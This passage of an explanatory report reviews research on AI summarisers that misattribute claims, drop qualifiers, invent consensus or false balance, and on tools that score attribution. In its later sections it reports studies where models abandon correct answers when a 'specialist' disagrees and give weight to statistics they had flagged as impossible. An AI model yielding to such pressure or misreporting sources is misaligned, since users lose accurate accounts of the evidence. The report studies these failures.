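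The two studies found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalized conclusions at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable word, and recommended using that value. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at 0, mostly increases. The studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result supports a general rule.

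### Why qualifiers disappear

Some models may treat an unqualified statement as better science writing. In Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), *Generics in science communication*, 432 people and two models rated conclusions from psychology and medicine. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics (unqualified generalizations) as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The people and models also chose the best way to report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek.

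This could explain why ChatGPT drops qualifiers, but not why DeepSeek does. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with, and found no meaningful correlation. Models may instead imitate the confident tone of genres such as science journalism. Training on human ratings could also encourage this tone if raters prefer answers that sound decisive.

More recent systems can get the numbers right and still overstate what a study covers. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked five research papers written by AI systems and found almost no wrong numbers. The remaining errors were claims about more methods or settings than the study had tested. Five papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and these systems were writing papers rather than summarizing them.

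Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much an AI summary removes matters less than whether readers can recover the missing context. Readers of "Brandt supports the tax with reservations" don't learn what the reservations are, but they know there is something to look up, unlike readers of "Brandt supports the tax."

### Changes in tone

A model can keep a speaker's claims and still change how favourable they sound. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured this in summaries of news interviews and Amazon product reviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in an average of 26.42% of cases across all the models tested.

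The quarter of summaries that changed the tone include shifts to or from neutral as well as reversals. An earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes for four models. In news interviews, between 9% and 13% of summaries turned a negative source neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral one negative. Fewer than 1% switched between positive and negative. GPT-4o mini's labelling mistakes would also count as changes in tone.

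According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the models were mostly small ones, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so current models may do better. The announcement also describes a test in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, so typical summaries would presumably have less effect.

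A single tone label for a whole interview cannot show whose tone a summary changed. If the summary makes a critic sound neutral, readers may think the critic shares the position of someone who is undecided. The label would change in the same way if the summary left the critic out.

### Findings that differ without contradicting each other

Before a summarizer can group or contrast two claims, it has to determine whether they are about the same thing. Brandt's claim that the tax reduces purchases of sugary drinks is compatible with Duarte's claim that it does not reduce obesity, since people who buy fewer sugary drinks may eat more sweets. Similarly, two teams that report opposite effects of a drug on the level of a protein can both be right if they used different doses, studied different tissues or measured at different times. A summary can misreport such findings by describing a dispute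 that does not exist or by merging two precise results into a vague report of "mixed effects".

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested whether models can recognize which findings belong together. In their puzzle, several laboratories have run some of the same experiments, and the true result of each shared experiment is the same in every laboratory that ran it. A copying accident has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are reversed.

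Let *x* be 0 for a laboratory whose records are correct and 1 for one whose records are reversed. The symbol ⊕ gives 0 if two values are the same and 1 if they differ. If A and B report the same result for a shared experiment, B and C agree on another, and A and C disagree on a third, then:

*x*(A) ⊕ *x*(B) = 0

*x*(B) ⊕ *x*(C) = 0

*x*(A) ⊕ *x*(C) = 1

No answer satisfies all three conditions, because the first two imply that A and C match. The model has to find the answer that satisfies the most. The real puzzles had twelve laboratories and 24 conditions. One answer satisfied 23 of them, another satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21.

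The researchers gave the models 48 puzzles, each in five forms. One form stated the conditions directly. In the other four, the models had to infer most of the conditions from 44 short laboratory reports, such as a report that a treatment had reduced a gene's activity. The table shows how often each model found the best answer.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
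| The conditions, stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which the runner-up fits expected biology better | 65% | 27% |
| Reports in which expected biology favours neither answer | 77% | 79% |
| The first set of reports, with a request to put the problem in formal terms | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

Claude could solve the underlying puzzle, but when the runner-up made more biological sense, Claude chose it 71% of the time, compared with 2% when biology favoured neither answer. Adding one sentence about how the experiments were paired raised Claude's score from 44% to 92%, which suggests that Claude had trouble seeing which reports to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, and its changes in the two matching comparisons could be due to chance. It had also helped write the experiments' descriptions, though it solved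 the puzzles in fresh sessions.

Zeevi and colleagues do not treat the best-supported answer as the better scientific judgment. In real research, a result that contradicts well-established biology is often a mistake. But a summary of who reported what should include a surprising result even if it is implausible. If Duarte's data contradict what most researchers expect, a model could make the same kind of error by reading the data as support for the usual view. The study does not test this directly, because the models solved puzzles rather than writing summaries.

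### Positions lost when AI agents discuss an issue

Some developers have several copies of a model, called agents, discuss a question before they settle on an answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a framework called DelibTrace to track what such discussions lose. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the background of an issue into short facts and marks those whose omission could change how someone judges the issue. These are the critical facts.
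2. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting answer, yes or no, to a question about the issue.
3. The agents read each other's replies and respond, for three rounds.
4. After each round, a model records which facts and which answer each reply contains.

The issues were 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit, on which human judges had disagreed, and 1,044 news topics. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5.

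At the start, the agents' replies together contained almost every critical fact. After three rounds, 22% to 72% of these facts no longer appeared in any agent's reply, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could read whose replies. The interaction between agents caused most of the loss. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they all read each other's replies, but 19% when they wrote three rounds without seeing them.

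The study also reports losses of 61% to 85% for individual agents, but these are harder to interpret because an agent's score falls both when it drops one of its own facts and when it adopts a fact from another agent, which is one purpose of a discussion.

Specific facts disappeared more often than general ones. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present in at least one reply would support a misleading account of the issue in 65% of the moral dilemmas and 58% of the news topics. When only the facts that every agent still mentioned were considered, the figure was around 90% or higher. Each remaining fact could be true but lack the conditions needed to understand it, as when a summary keeps Brandt's point about purchases and drops the one about obesity.

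The agents' answers also became more alike. The researchers measured this with entropy. If *p* is the share of agents who answer yes, then:

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

With four agents, the entropy *H* is 0.69 if they are split evenly, 0.56 if they are split three to one, and 0 if they all agree. *H* fell as the discussions went on. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept it much higher, but they lost facts at nearly the same rate. So a discussion can keep two sides and still lose much of what each side had to say. If Adeyemi and Brandt favoured the tax for different reasons, entropy would not reveal a merger of their positions, because both would count as "yes".

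The agents' final positions were related to the model's own leanings. In 59% to 76% of cases, the majority's final answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the same happens when a model summarizes people's views, the merged position may lean towards the model's own answer.

But these losses don't measure how often models make errors when they summarize human debates. The agents were participants who could change their minds or drop a weak argument for good reasons, and nobody had asked them to report what the others thought. If an agent really gives up its position, a summary that reports agreement is accurate. A model that summarizes a panel also works from a complete transcript, whereas the agents had to repeat facts to keep them in the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues say that some compression is necessary and that future work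 should separate it from harmful loss.

The results are more relevant to systems in which several agents write a summary together, or in which each draft is based only on the previous one. In these systems, a qualifier dropped early is hard to recover, and repeated paraphrasing of radiology reports shows that such changes can build up. A direct test would start with a transcript of people whose positions and reasons are known, then count how many of those positions and reasons remain distinct after each draft.

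## Invented consensus and invented controversy

A summary that merges Brandt's position with Adeyemi's misreports one or both of them. If it also states that experts agree, it misreports the whole field, including people whose work the model never received. A model can also make the opposite error and present a question as disputed when nearly everyone who studies it gives the same answer. To avoid both errors, the model needs evidence of how many experts hold each view, which a handful of documents on the subject often doesn't contain.

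### Three claims about agreement

"These sources agree", "most experts agree" and "the question is settled" are different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| These sources agree | A statement from every source on the same question | One source that gives a different answer, or no answer |
| Most experts agree | A survey of the field, or a reliable review that reports the balance of opinion | A majority with another view or no view, whatever these sources hold |
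| The question is settled | Strong evidence from independent lines of research, with the serious objections answered | A credible objection that research has not resolved, even if few experts raise it |

Experts can agree on the answer to a question that isn't settled. For example, a single trial might lead most of them to expect that a sugar tax will reduce obesity. They can also agree that a question is open.

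Small changes in wording can turn the first claim into the third. Suppose a search on sugar taxes returns five papers, and "All five papers report lower obesity" is an accurate summary. "Research shows that sugar taxes reduce obesity" omits that there were only five papers. "Experts agree that sugar taxes reduce obesity" turns a claim about papers into one about people, most of whom wrote none of the five. "It is well established that sugar taxes reduce obesity" mentions neither the papers nor the people. As with overgeneralized findings, each change broadens the claim by removing a restriction.

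A reader can learn little about a field from five papers. Even if one expert in five rejected a view, five papers by experts picked at random would all support it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Search results also aren't a random sample. A search for "evidence that sugar taxes reduce obesity" is more likely to return papers that report such evidence, and several of the papers may analyse the same trial.

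Even in a small group, measured agreement depends on how researchers count people who say nothing. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, studied 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle online. About a fifth of the participants never posted, and between 24% and 57% of the groups counted as reaching full consensus, depending on the scoring rule. Shao then had AI agents replay the discussions, each starting from one participant's original answer. In comparisons that corrected for differences in scoring or participation, the agents reached full consensus about 34 percentage points more often than the people did, or 44 points with models in reasoning mode. This makes simulating a panel a poor way to find out whether its members would agree.

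### Speculation reported as consensus

Physicists have tried for four decades to explain high-temperature superconductivity, and they still disagree. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. The cuprates, a class of copper-containing materials, do so at temperatures that the conventional theory cannot explain, although even the best of them need cooling to about −140 °C. A newcomer faces thousands of papers and several competing theories.

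Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, asked 12 experts on these materials to write questions that test deep knowledge of the research. Some of the 67 questions had widely accepted answers, and others concerned open disputes. The researchers also built a library of 1,726 experimental papers. They gathered the references from 15 review articles that the experts recommended and added 28 recent papers, which gave them 3,279 papers in total. They then used a language model to separate the experimental papers from the theoretical ones.

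Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built answered from the library. Nine of the experts graded the written answers as bad (0), OK (1) or good (2) on several criteria, without knowing which system wrote which answer. One criterion, balanced perspective, was whether an answer gave several views where the field disagrees.

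NotebookLM scored highest for balance, and its lead over each of the other five is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001 for each). *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Google's account of the study (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), reports that the custom system and Gemini completed the top three. The gap between these two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.54).

Guo and colleagues conclude that a curated library improves answers, but the evidence that it improves balance is less clear. The researchers told NotebookLM to summarize the major points of view, which could explain part of its lead in balance. The custom system used the same library and a prompt that also mentioned different points of view, but its answers were no more balanced than Gemini's were with the web. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the custom system's simpler search.

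The experts commented that the models confused speculative claims with accepted consensus. Venugopalan and Kim describe this mainly as a problem with the systems that searched the web. Guo and colleagues suspect that unvetted web content in the training data caused it. The answers also tended to sound authoritative, so the error is hard to notice for the students who most need such a tool.

NotebookLM made the opposite mistake on a question about how electrons pair up in cuprates. The pairing could be about equally strong in all directions (s-wave), or it could vary with direction and vanish in some (d-wave). NotebookLM correctly reported that most of the evidence supports d-wave pairing. But for one group of cuprates, it also listed s-wave pairing as a proposal based on early measurements, then added that other evidence pointed to d-wave pairing, as if the two findings were still competing.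 Later papers in the library had already revised the early conclusion.

The search step can also distort how much support a view seems to have. One question was about the evidence that a quantum critical point, a kind of phase change at absolute zero, shapes the behaviour of cuprates. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, but the best written answer covered only a few. The systems missed relevant papers in the library that did not contain the phrase "quantum critical point". A summary based on such a search could make a well-supported view look marginal.

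These systems are now two years old. Some of the experts noticed that newer models wrote better answers, but they did not repeat the grading. More recently, *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested models on a narrower task, using papers on one suspected link between a microbe and cancer, which the researchers chose partly because the evidence conflicts. As the title states, models could match experts at this task. Describing a dispute requires judging each paper well, but that doesn't show how the experts in the field divide.

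### Counting support across thousands of papers

Another approach is to have a model read papers one at a time and let a program add up the results. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, did this for superconductivity:

1. They collected 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited 10% from each year, about 17,900 papers.
2. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the topics into nine mechanisms that might cause superconductivity.
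3. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave each paper a score for each mechanism, from 0 for "not relevant" to 5 for "fully supportive". The prompt included about 25 abstracts that experts had already scored.

Of the papers scored, 5,446 had at least one score above 0, and these supported an average of 1.79 mechanisms each. Magnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations and strong repulsion between electrons received the most support. The mix of supported mechanisms changed when physicists discovered new kinds of superconductor.

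The scale has no score for opposing a mechanism, so a paper that refutes one would presumably get a 0, the same as a paper on another subject. The totals therefore show how many papers support each mechanism but not how many reject it, and a summary of a disagreement needs both.

To test the method, Cheng and colleagues rescored 50 randomly chosen papers. They reworded the prompt and the abstracts, varied the temperature setting and tried five OpenAI models. The ranking of the mechanisms and the overall spread of scores changed little, and the largest differences were between models. The paper concludes that the method extracts "reliable scientific knowledge".

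Stable scores can still be wrong. Each score has three parts:

score = correct score + shared error + random error

Repeating the measurement reveals only random error. If all the models treat an abstract that merely mentions a mechanism as supporting it, they will repeat that mistake under every prompt. The sample of 50 papers was also small. Only about 30% of the full set had any score above 0, so the sample probably included about 15 such papers. The test may mostly show that models consistently recognize papers on other subjects.

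Cheng and colleagues also point out that many of the patterns match known physics. For example, papers that support magnetic fluctuations often use neutron scattering, which detects magnetism. This match is better evidence of accuracy than stability is, but it only confirms what experts already expected. A direct test would have physicists score a few hundred abstracts without seeing the model's scores.

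The researchers then weighted each score by the paper's citations and by how new its methods were:

weighted score = *Z* × score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × (2026 − *t*))

Here *t* is the year scientists introduced a technique the paper uses, the average is over all the paper's techniques, and *Z* is a constant that rescales the results. A paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100, and a technique from 2006 counts 2.7 times as much as one from 1986. But scientists also cite papers to criticize them, and the method counts those citations like any others, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

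For superconductors made of a single element, such as lead, the weighting shifted support away from crystal vibrations, the textbook explanation, and towards other mechanisms. The paper interprets this as a sign of emerging reinterpretations. The shift could equally be a product of the weights, in which case the formula has created a controversy that few physicists would recognize.

The results support a claim about what a set of highly cited papers argues, but they don't show what most physicists think. A large laboratory can publish fifty papers in favour of one mechanism, and someone who supported it in 1990 may have changed their mind since.

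### When counting papers gives the wrong answer

Even a correct count of papers can mislead readers. Suppose five equally precise trials of a treatment each find an improvement of one standard error. Statistical significance usually requires 1.96 standard errors, so none of the trials finds a significant effect. Combining them keeps the average improvement the same but divides the standard error by √5, so the improvement becomes about 2.24 standard errors, which is significant. "All five trials found no significant effect" is true, but readers would take it as agreement that the treatment doesn't work, when together the trials suggest that it does.

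A meta-analysis combines medical trials in this way, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) used published meta-analyses to test whether summaries of trials reached the right overall conclusion. It also tested whether summaries of film reviews reflected the share of critics who liked the film.

With the film reviews, the tone of GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of positive reviews, compared with 0.84 for human summaries, although GPT-4's were about four times as long. When the researchers deleted some of the positive or negative reviews to change the balance, GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.68. One explanation they offer is that models had memorized the original summaries. If so, GPT-4 was partly reporting a memorized consensus instead of the one in the reviews it received.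 Most of the older models kept nearly the same tone until the balance had changed a great deal. Their summaries also changed when the same reviews appeared in a different order.

For the medical trials, the researchers removed studies so that the correct conclusion changed from an effect to no effect, or the reverse. GPT-4's conclusions matched the meta-analysis in 64% of cases before the removal and 53% after. These figures are rough, because when software classified the conclusions of summaries written by human experts, the results matched the meta-analysis only 69% of the time. The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may respond better to such changes.

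### Conflicting search results

Sources can give different answers without disagreeing. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes search results for "When did Toyota first come?" that gave the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, among others. The extracts looked contradictory, but the full articles were about different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car. A model that saw only the extracts could wrongly report a dispute among historians.

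Cattan and colleagues collected 458 searches, with about nine results each. Two annotators classified how the results for each search related to each other and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. The study defined the right kind of answer for each case. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in reasoning mode, gave that kind of answer, both with an ordinary prompt and after naming the type of conflict.

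| How the results relate | Right kind of answer | Searches | Ordinary prompt | Type named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | One clear answer without hedging | 161 | 78% | 75% |
| They answer different versions of the question | A combined answer, not framed as a debate | 115 | 83% | 83% |
| Opinions or findings conflict | A neutral summary of the different views | 115 | 36% | 73% |
| Some are outdated or false | The current, correct answer | 67 | 74% | 76% |

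Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the answers, so it was in effect evaluating its own work, though its verdicts matched human verdicts in 89 of 100 cases.

Gemini did worst on real disputes. In a sample of its failures, answers to disputed questions either gave only one view or strongly favoured one of several. Yet the search results supported 96% of the factual sentences in its answers overall, so a one-sided answer could easily pass a faithfulness check.

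When the search results agreed, or when some were merely out of date, Gemini usually failed in the opposite way, by hedging or mentioning alternative answers, which suggests a dispute that doesn't exist. When it named the type of conflict before answering, its score on disputes doubled, but its score on searches where the results agreed fell slightly. A prompt that tells a model to look for disagreement can therefore make its answers worse when there is none.

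Most of the remaining difficulty is in recognizing the type of conflict. When the researchers supplied the correct type, Gemini gave the right kind of answer for 88% of disputes and 90% of searches without a conflict. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the type correctly 65% of the time. Cattan and colleagues chose searches likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary searches go wrong.

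In an expert dispute, the last two rows of the table are hard to tell apart. A summarizer should report a minority finding if it is part of an ongoing disagreement and set it aside if later work has refuted it. The summarizer therefore has to judge which sources are credible before it can choose the right kind of answer.

### How models weigh sources that disagree

Several studies have tested how models choose an answer when sources disagree. They measure which answer the model gives, not how accurately it reports each source's position. But a model has to choose an answer in the same way when it writes "the evidence suggests".

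Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. The models then gave their own estimate. The study measured one source's influence as follows:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (this source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A source's influence is 0 if the model followed the other sources and 1 if it adopted that source's number. In one case, an analyst estimated that a company kept 49% of its customers, while the other sources put the figure at about 82%. A model that answered 60% would have given the analyst an influence of (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67.

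When the analyst gave only a number, the models' answers moved only a little towards it. Adding a plausible description of the method moved them most of the way to the analyst's estimate, and adding valid statistics moved them further. Pradhan and Goley then replaced the valid statistics with impossible ones, such as a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With the 2,400 customers in the scenario, that interval should have been about 4 percentage points wide. On average, the impossible statistics added 74% as much influence as the valid ones.

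All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim about customers by itself. In the chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious but still gave the analyst's number significant weight. Telling the models exactly which statistical checks to run did not solve the problem. Some then gave less weight to the impossible statistics, but they also gave less weight to valid ones.

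An answer of 60% also matches nobody's position in the chat. If a model reported that "the sources suggest about 60%", it would invent a consensus by averaging conflicting estimates.

Calling a source an expert can change a model's answer too. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and law, each with a text meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving reasons. They described that assistant either as a specialist or only as another assistant. GPT-4o mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the other assistant was called a specialist, compared with 10.0% when it was not. The specialist label made four of the five models change more answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash change fewer.

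Changing an answer helps if the first one was wrong. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that the model abandons, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

Accuracy rises only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts with 90% correct answers must therefore be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. None of the five models was selective enough when a specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost accuracy because they gave in to disagreement with or without the specialist label.

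Newer models seem less sensitive to the expert label. When anonymous and expert critics gave the same argument, the label raised the rate of reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models, but by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and a version of GPT-5.6. In a separate test, only Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy.

The wording of a claim can affect whom a model treats as an authority. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), adults in 24 countries trusted a scientist more than a spiritual leader on obscure New Age statements. Models favoured the spiritual leader and switched to the scientist only when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. Expert disputes often involve people from different fields. If Adeyemi is an economist and Duarte a doctor, a model might treat Duarte as the greater authority on obesity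 even if Adeyemi ran the largest trial.

### False balance

People who write about disagreements have long argued over whether to list every view or to weight views by the evidence. Wikipedia's due weight rule is a version of the second approach. The main argument for weighting is that readers infer from a list how much support each view has. If a summary gives one sentence each to the views that vaccines are safe and that they are not, many readers will conclude that scientists are divided. Researchers in science communication have warned for years that such false balance weakens the public's sense of what scientists agree on. A full list can also revive abandoned ideas, as NotebookLM's answer on s-wave pairing did.

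The argument for listing every view starts with who assigns the weights. If the model does, it may give a source with impossible statistics more weight than an honest source that gives only a number. Weighting by popularity is also risky in an open field like cuprate research, where the right explanation could be one that few physicists now support. Readers can look up how much support a listed view has, but they won't look up a view that the summary left out. A user who asks who believes what is asking about people, so the answer should include Duarte even if Duarte is wrong.

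The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a summary can give the views in one sentence and the support for each in another. In the invented debate, it could report that Duarte thinks the tax has no effect on obesity, then add that 6% of economists in a recent survey agreed. The second sentence must be based on a real survey or review. When the evidence is overwhelming, as for evolution, leaving out the second sentence would mislead readers about the state of the science.

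Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the common worry that models drift into false balance to please a sceptical user. The study used 135,000 answers from three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The prompts ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. Some were questions about established facts, while others stated a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides.

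None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B asserted the consensus almost three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5 7B also asserted it more often, though in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B barely changed.

Mistral may have kept its position only because it didn't detect the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal vectors whether a prompt was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral.

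There were exceptions to the overall result. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when users were sceptical about vaccines. In climate change conversations with five rounds of growing pressure, Llama stated established facts less firmly but rejected myths more firmly, and Qwen became less firm overall. These models are small and no longer new, and counting phrases can miss false balance expressed in other words. Cheon also asked the models questions without giving them any documents, and a model that firmly defends vaccines in conversation could still give equal space to both sides when it summarizes a hearing with one vaccine researcher and one opponent.

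## How attribution errors are detected and counted

Anyone with the transcript can check a short summary by hand, but comparing several models takes thousands of checks, so researchers leave most of them to programs. These programs usually look for statements that the source doesn't support, and some treat "Duarte says the tax fails" and "the tax fails" as the same statement.

### Entailment checkers and reported speech

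An *entailment checker* is a model that estimates whether a source text supports a given sentence. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To check a summary, a program uses passages from the source as premises and the summary's sentences as hypotheses. It typically counts a sentence as supported if entailment is the most probable of the three.

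Suppose the premise is "Duarte says the tax fails." The table compares the correct verdicts with those of a checker that ignores the holder.

| Hypothesis | Correct verdict | Verdict if the checker ignores the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Duarte says the tax fails. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The tax fails. | Neutral | Entailment |
| Chen says the tax fails. | Neutral | Entailment |

Such a checker would miss both unattributed assertions and misattributions. The problem is worse with transcripts if the program splits them into sentences and drops the speakers' names. The premise is then just "The tax fails", which does entail the second hypothesis, and even a perfect checker could not determine whether Chen or Duarte said it. Adding "Duarte said" to each of Duarte's sentences before the check restores the missing name.

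An automated checker may ignore who made a claim, even when the text says so. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two language models list the facts stated or implied in 30 short everyday sentences. People labelled a fact as wrong if the sentence did not justify it. The researchers then used DeBERTa, an entailment model, to check whether the sentences supported the listed facts. In one sentence, a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing, and DeBERTa accepted that the girl steals. In another, Robin tells Kai that she loves Kai's outfit, knowing that Kai wants to hear it, and DeBERTa accepted that Robin loves the outfit. The language models had listed both as facts, so using a language model as the checker doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

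DeBERTa accepted between 0% and 86% of the wrong facts, depending on the set of sentences and the model that had listed the facts. Some of these errors didn't involve reported speech. For example, DeBERTa accepted that a man had experienced cold weather when he had only anticipated it. It also sometimes rejected correct facts that followed "even though", which could matter when an expert says, "Even though people buy fewer sugary drinks, they don't lose weight."

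Linguists classify verbs by what a sentence implies about the truth of the claim that follows the verb, with and without "not". Ross and Pavlick (2019) used this classification to test an entailment checker in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* The table lists some of their verbs.

| Verb | The claim, after the plain verb | The claim, after the verb with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| know that | true | true |
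| show that | true | open |
| manage to | true | false |
| refuse to | false | open |
| say that, think that | open | open |

People rated about 3,000 pairs of sentences on a scale from −2 (the claim is definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). They often treated claims as true when the classification leaves their truth open. For example, they gave an average rating of 1.7 to the claim that a US government agency was unwilling to compromise, after reading only that the agency "has indicated" this. A checker based on BERT, an early language model from Google, showed the same tendency more strongly. The 137 verbs did not include "deny".

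Entailment checkers learn from human judgments like these, so a checker can match its training data well and still treat a reported claim as a fact. This makes sense in everyday life, where a colleague who says the train is late is usually right. In a dispute among experts, however, the checker would accept contradictory claims from both sides.

Early chatbots were much worse than people at checking whether one sentence follows from another. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) gave them sentences with words such as "allegedly" or "supposedly", then the same sentences without those words. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrongly reported that the second sentence followed from the first in 61% of cases, while people never made this error. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step made it report entailment less often after "think"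 and "hope", but also after "realize", where the claim does follow.

Current models distinguish a report from a fact, at least to some degree. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a conclusion was before and after they received a new piece of information. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 setups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimates moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, "someone said" moved the estimates 2 to 9 points less than "you learned". The data don't include a correct size for this difference, and Jhang did not ask the models whether the reported sentence was true, which a checker has to decide.

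Results for one verb may not apply to another. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) repeated Suzgun and colleagues' test of whether models can confirm a user's belief, but with 18 phrases in place of "I believe". Ten models were on average 50 percentage points more accurate when the user's claim was true than when it was false with one phrase, but 14 points less accurate with another. Negative phrases such as "I don't think" removed or reversed the usual gap. It is therefore worth testing a checker on the three hypotheses about Duarte with each verb that the summaries use, including "denies" and "doubts", before relying on it.

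### Scoring pairs of holder and position

Instead of checking sentences, a grader can list who holds what in the source and in the summary, then compare the two lists. Suppose a summary of the sugar-tax debate reads:

> Adeyemi holds that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity. Brandt holds that it cuts purchases of sugary drinks but that nobody has shown that it reduces obesity. Chen holds that it does not reduce obesity.

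The source contains four pairs of holder and position. The summary reports three, and two of them are correct, because Chen has received Duarte's view. The usual measures are:

precision = correct pairs / reported pairs = 2/3

recall = correct pairs / pairs in the source = 2/4

Precision and recall correspond to faithfulness and coverage. Cunningham and colleagues define similar measures for the arguments in a parliamentary debate and consider precision more important, since a summary has to leave some arguments out. But recall matters just as much in a dispute among four experts who each hold a different position.

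Unattributed assertions need a special rule because they otherwise don't lower precision. The sentence "A sugar tax substantially reduces obesity" names no holder, so it produces no pair of holder and claim. The grader can record it as a pair with a blank holder and count it as wrong.

The grader also has to decide when two wordings express the same position. If the rule is strict, fair paraphrases count as errors. If it is loose, the score misses changes in strength and conditions. Claims of agreement need separate treatment because one sentence can attribute a view to several people. Each of these can have its own score:

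| What pair scoring can miss | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "Duarte doubts that the tax reduces obesity." | Place the original and the summary's version on a five-point scale from firm denial to firm assertion, and record the distance. Here it is one step. |
| Conditions | "Brandt holds that the tax cuts purchases." | List the limits on each position and count how many the summary keeps. Here it is none of one. |
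| False agreement | "The four experts agree that the tax cuts purchases." | Split the sentence into one pair for each expert. Only Brandt's is correct, so precision is 1/4. |

The average error in strength should be calculated from the size of each error, regardless of direction. If Adeyemi and Duarte hold opposing views and a summary makes each sound one step less certain, the errors are in opposite directions on the scale and would otherwise average to zero, even though both experts sound more moderate than they are.

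Merging is easier to see when experts are compared in pairs. Four experts form six pairs, and since all four positions differ, readers of a good summary can tell the two experts in every pair apart. From "Adeyemi holds that the tax reduces obesity, while the others are sceptical", readers can do this only for the three pairs that include Adeyemi, so the summary scores 3/6.

A sentence about "most economists" can't be split into named pairs, so the grader should check it separately, against a survey or review.

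### Scoring the balance of arguments

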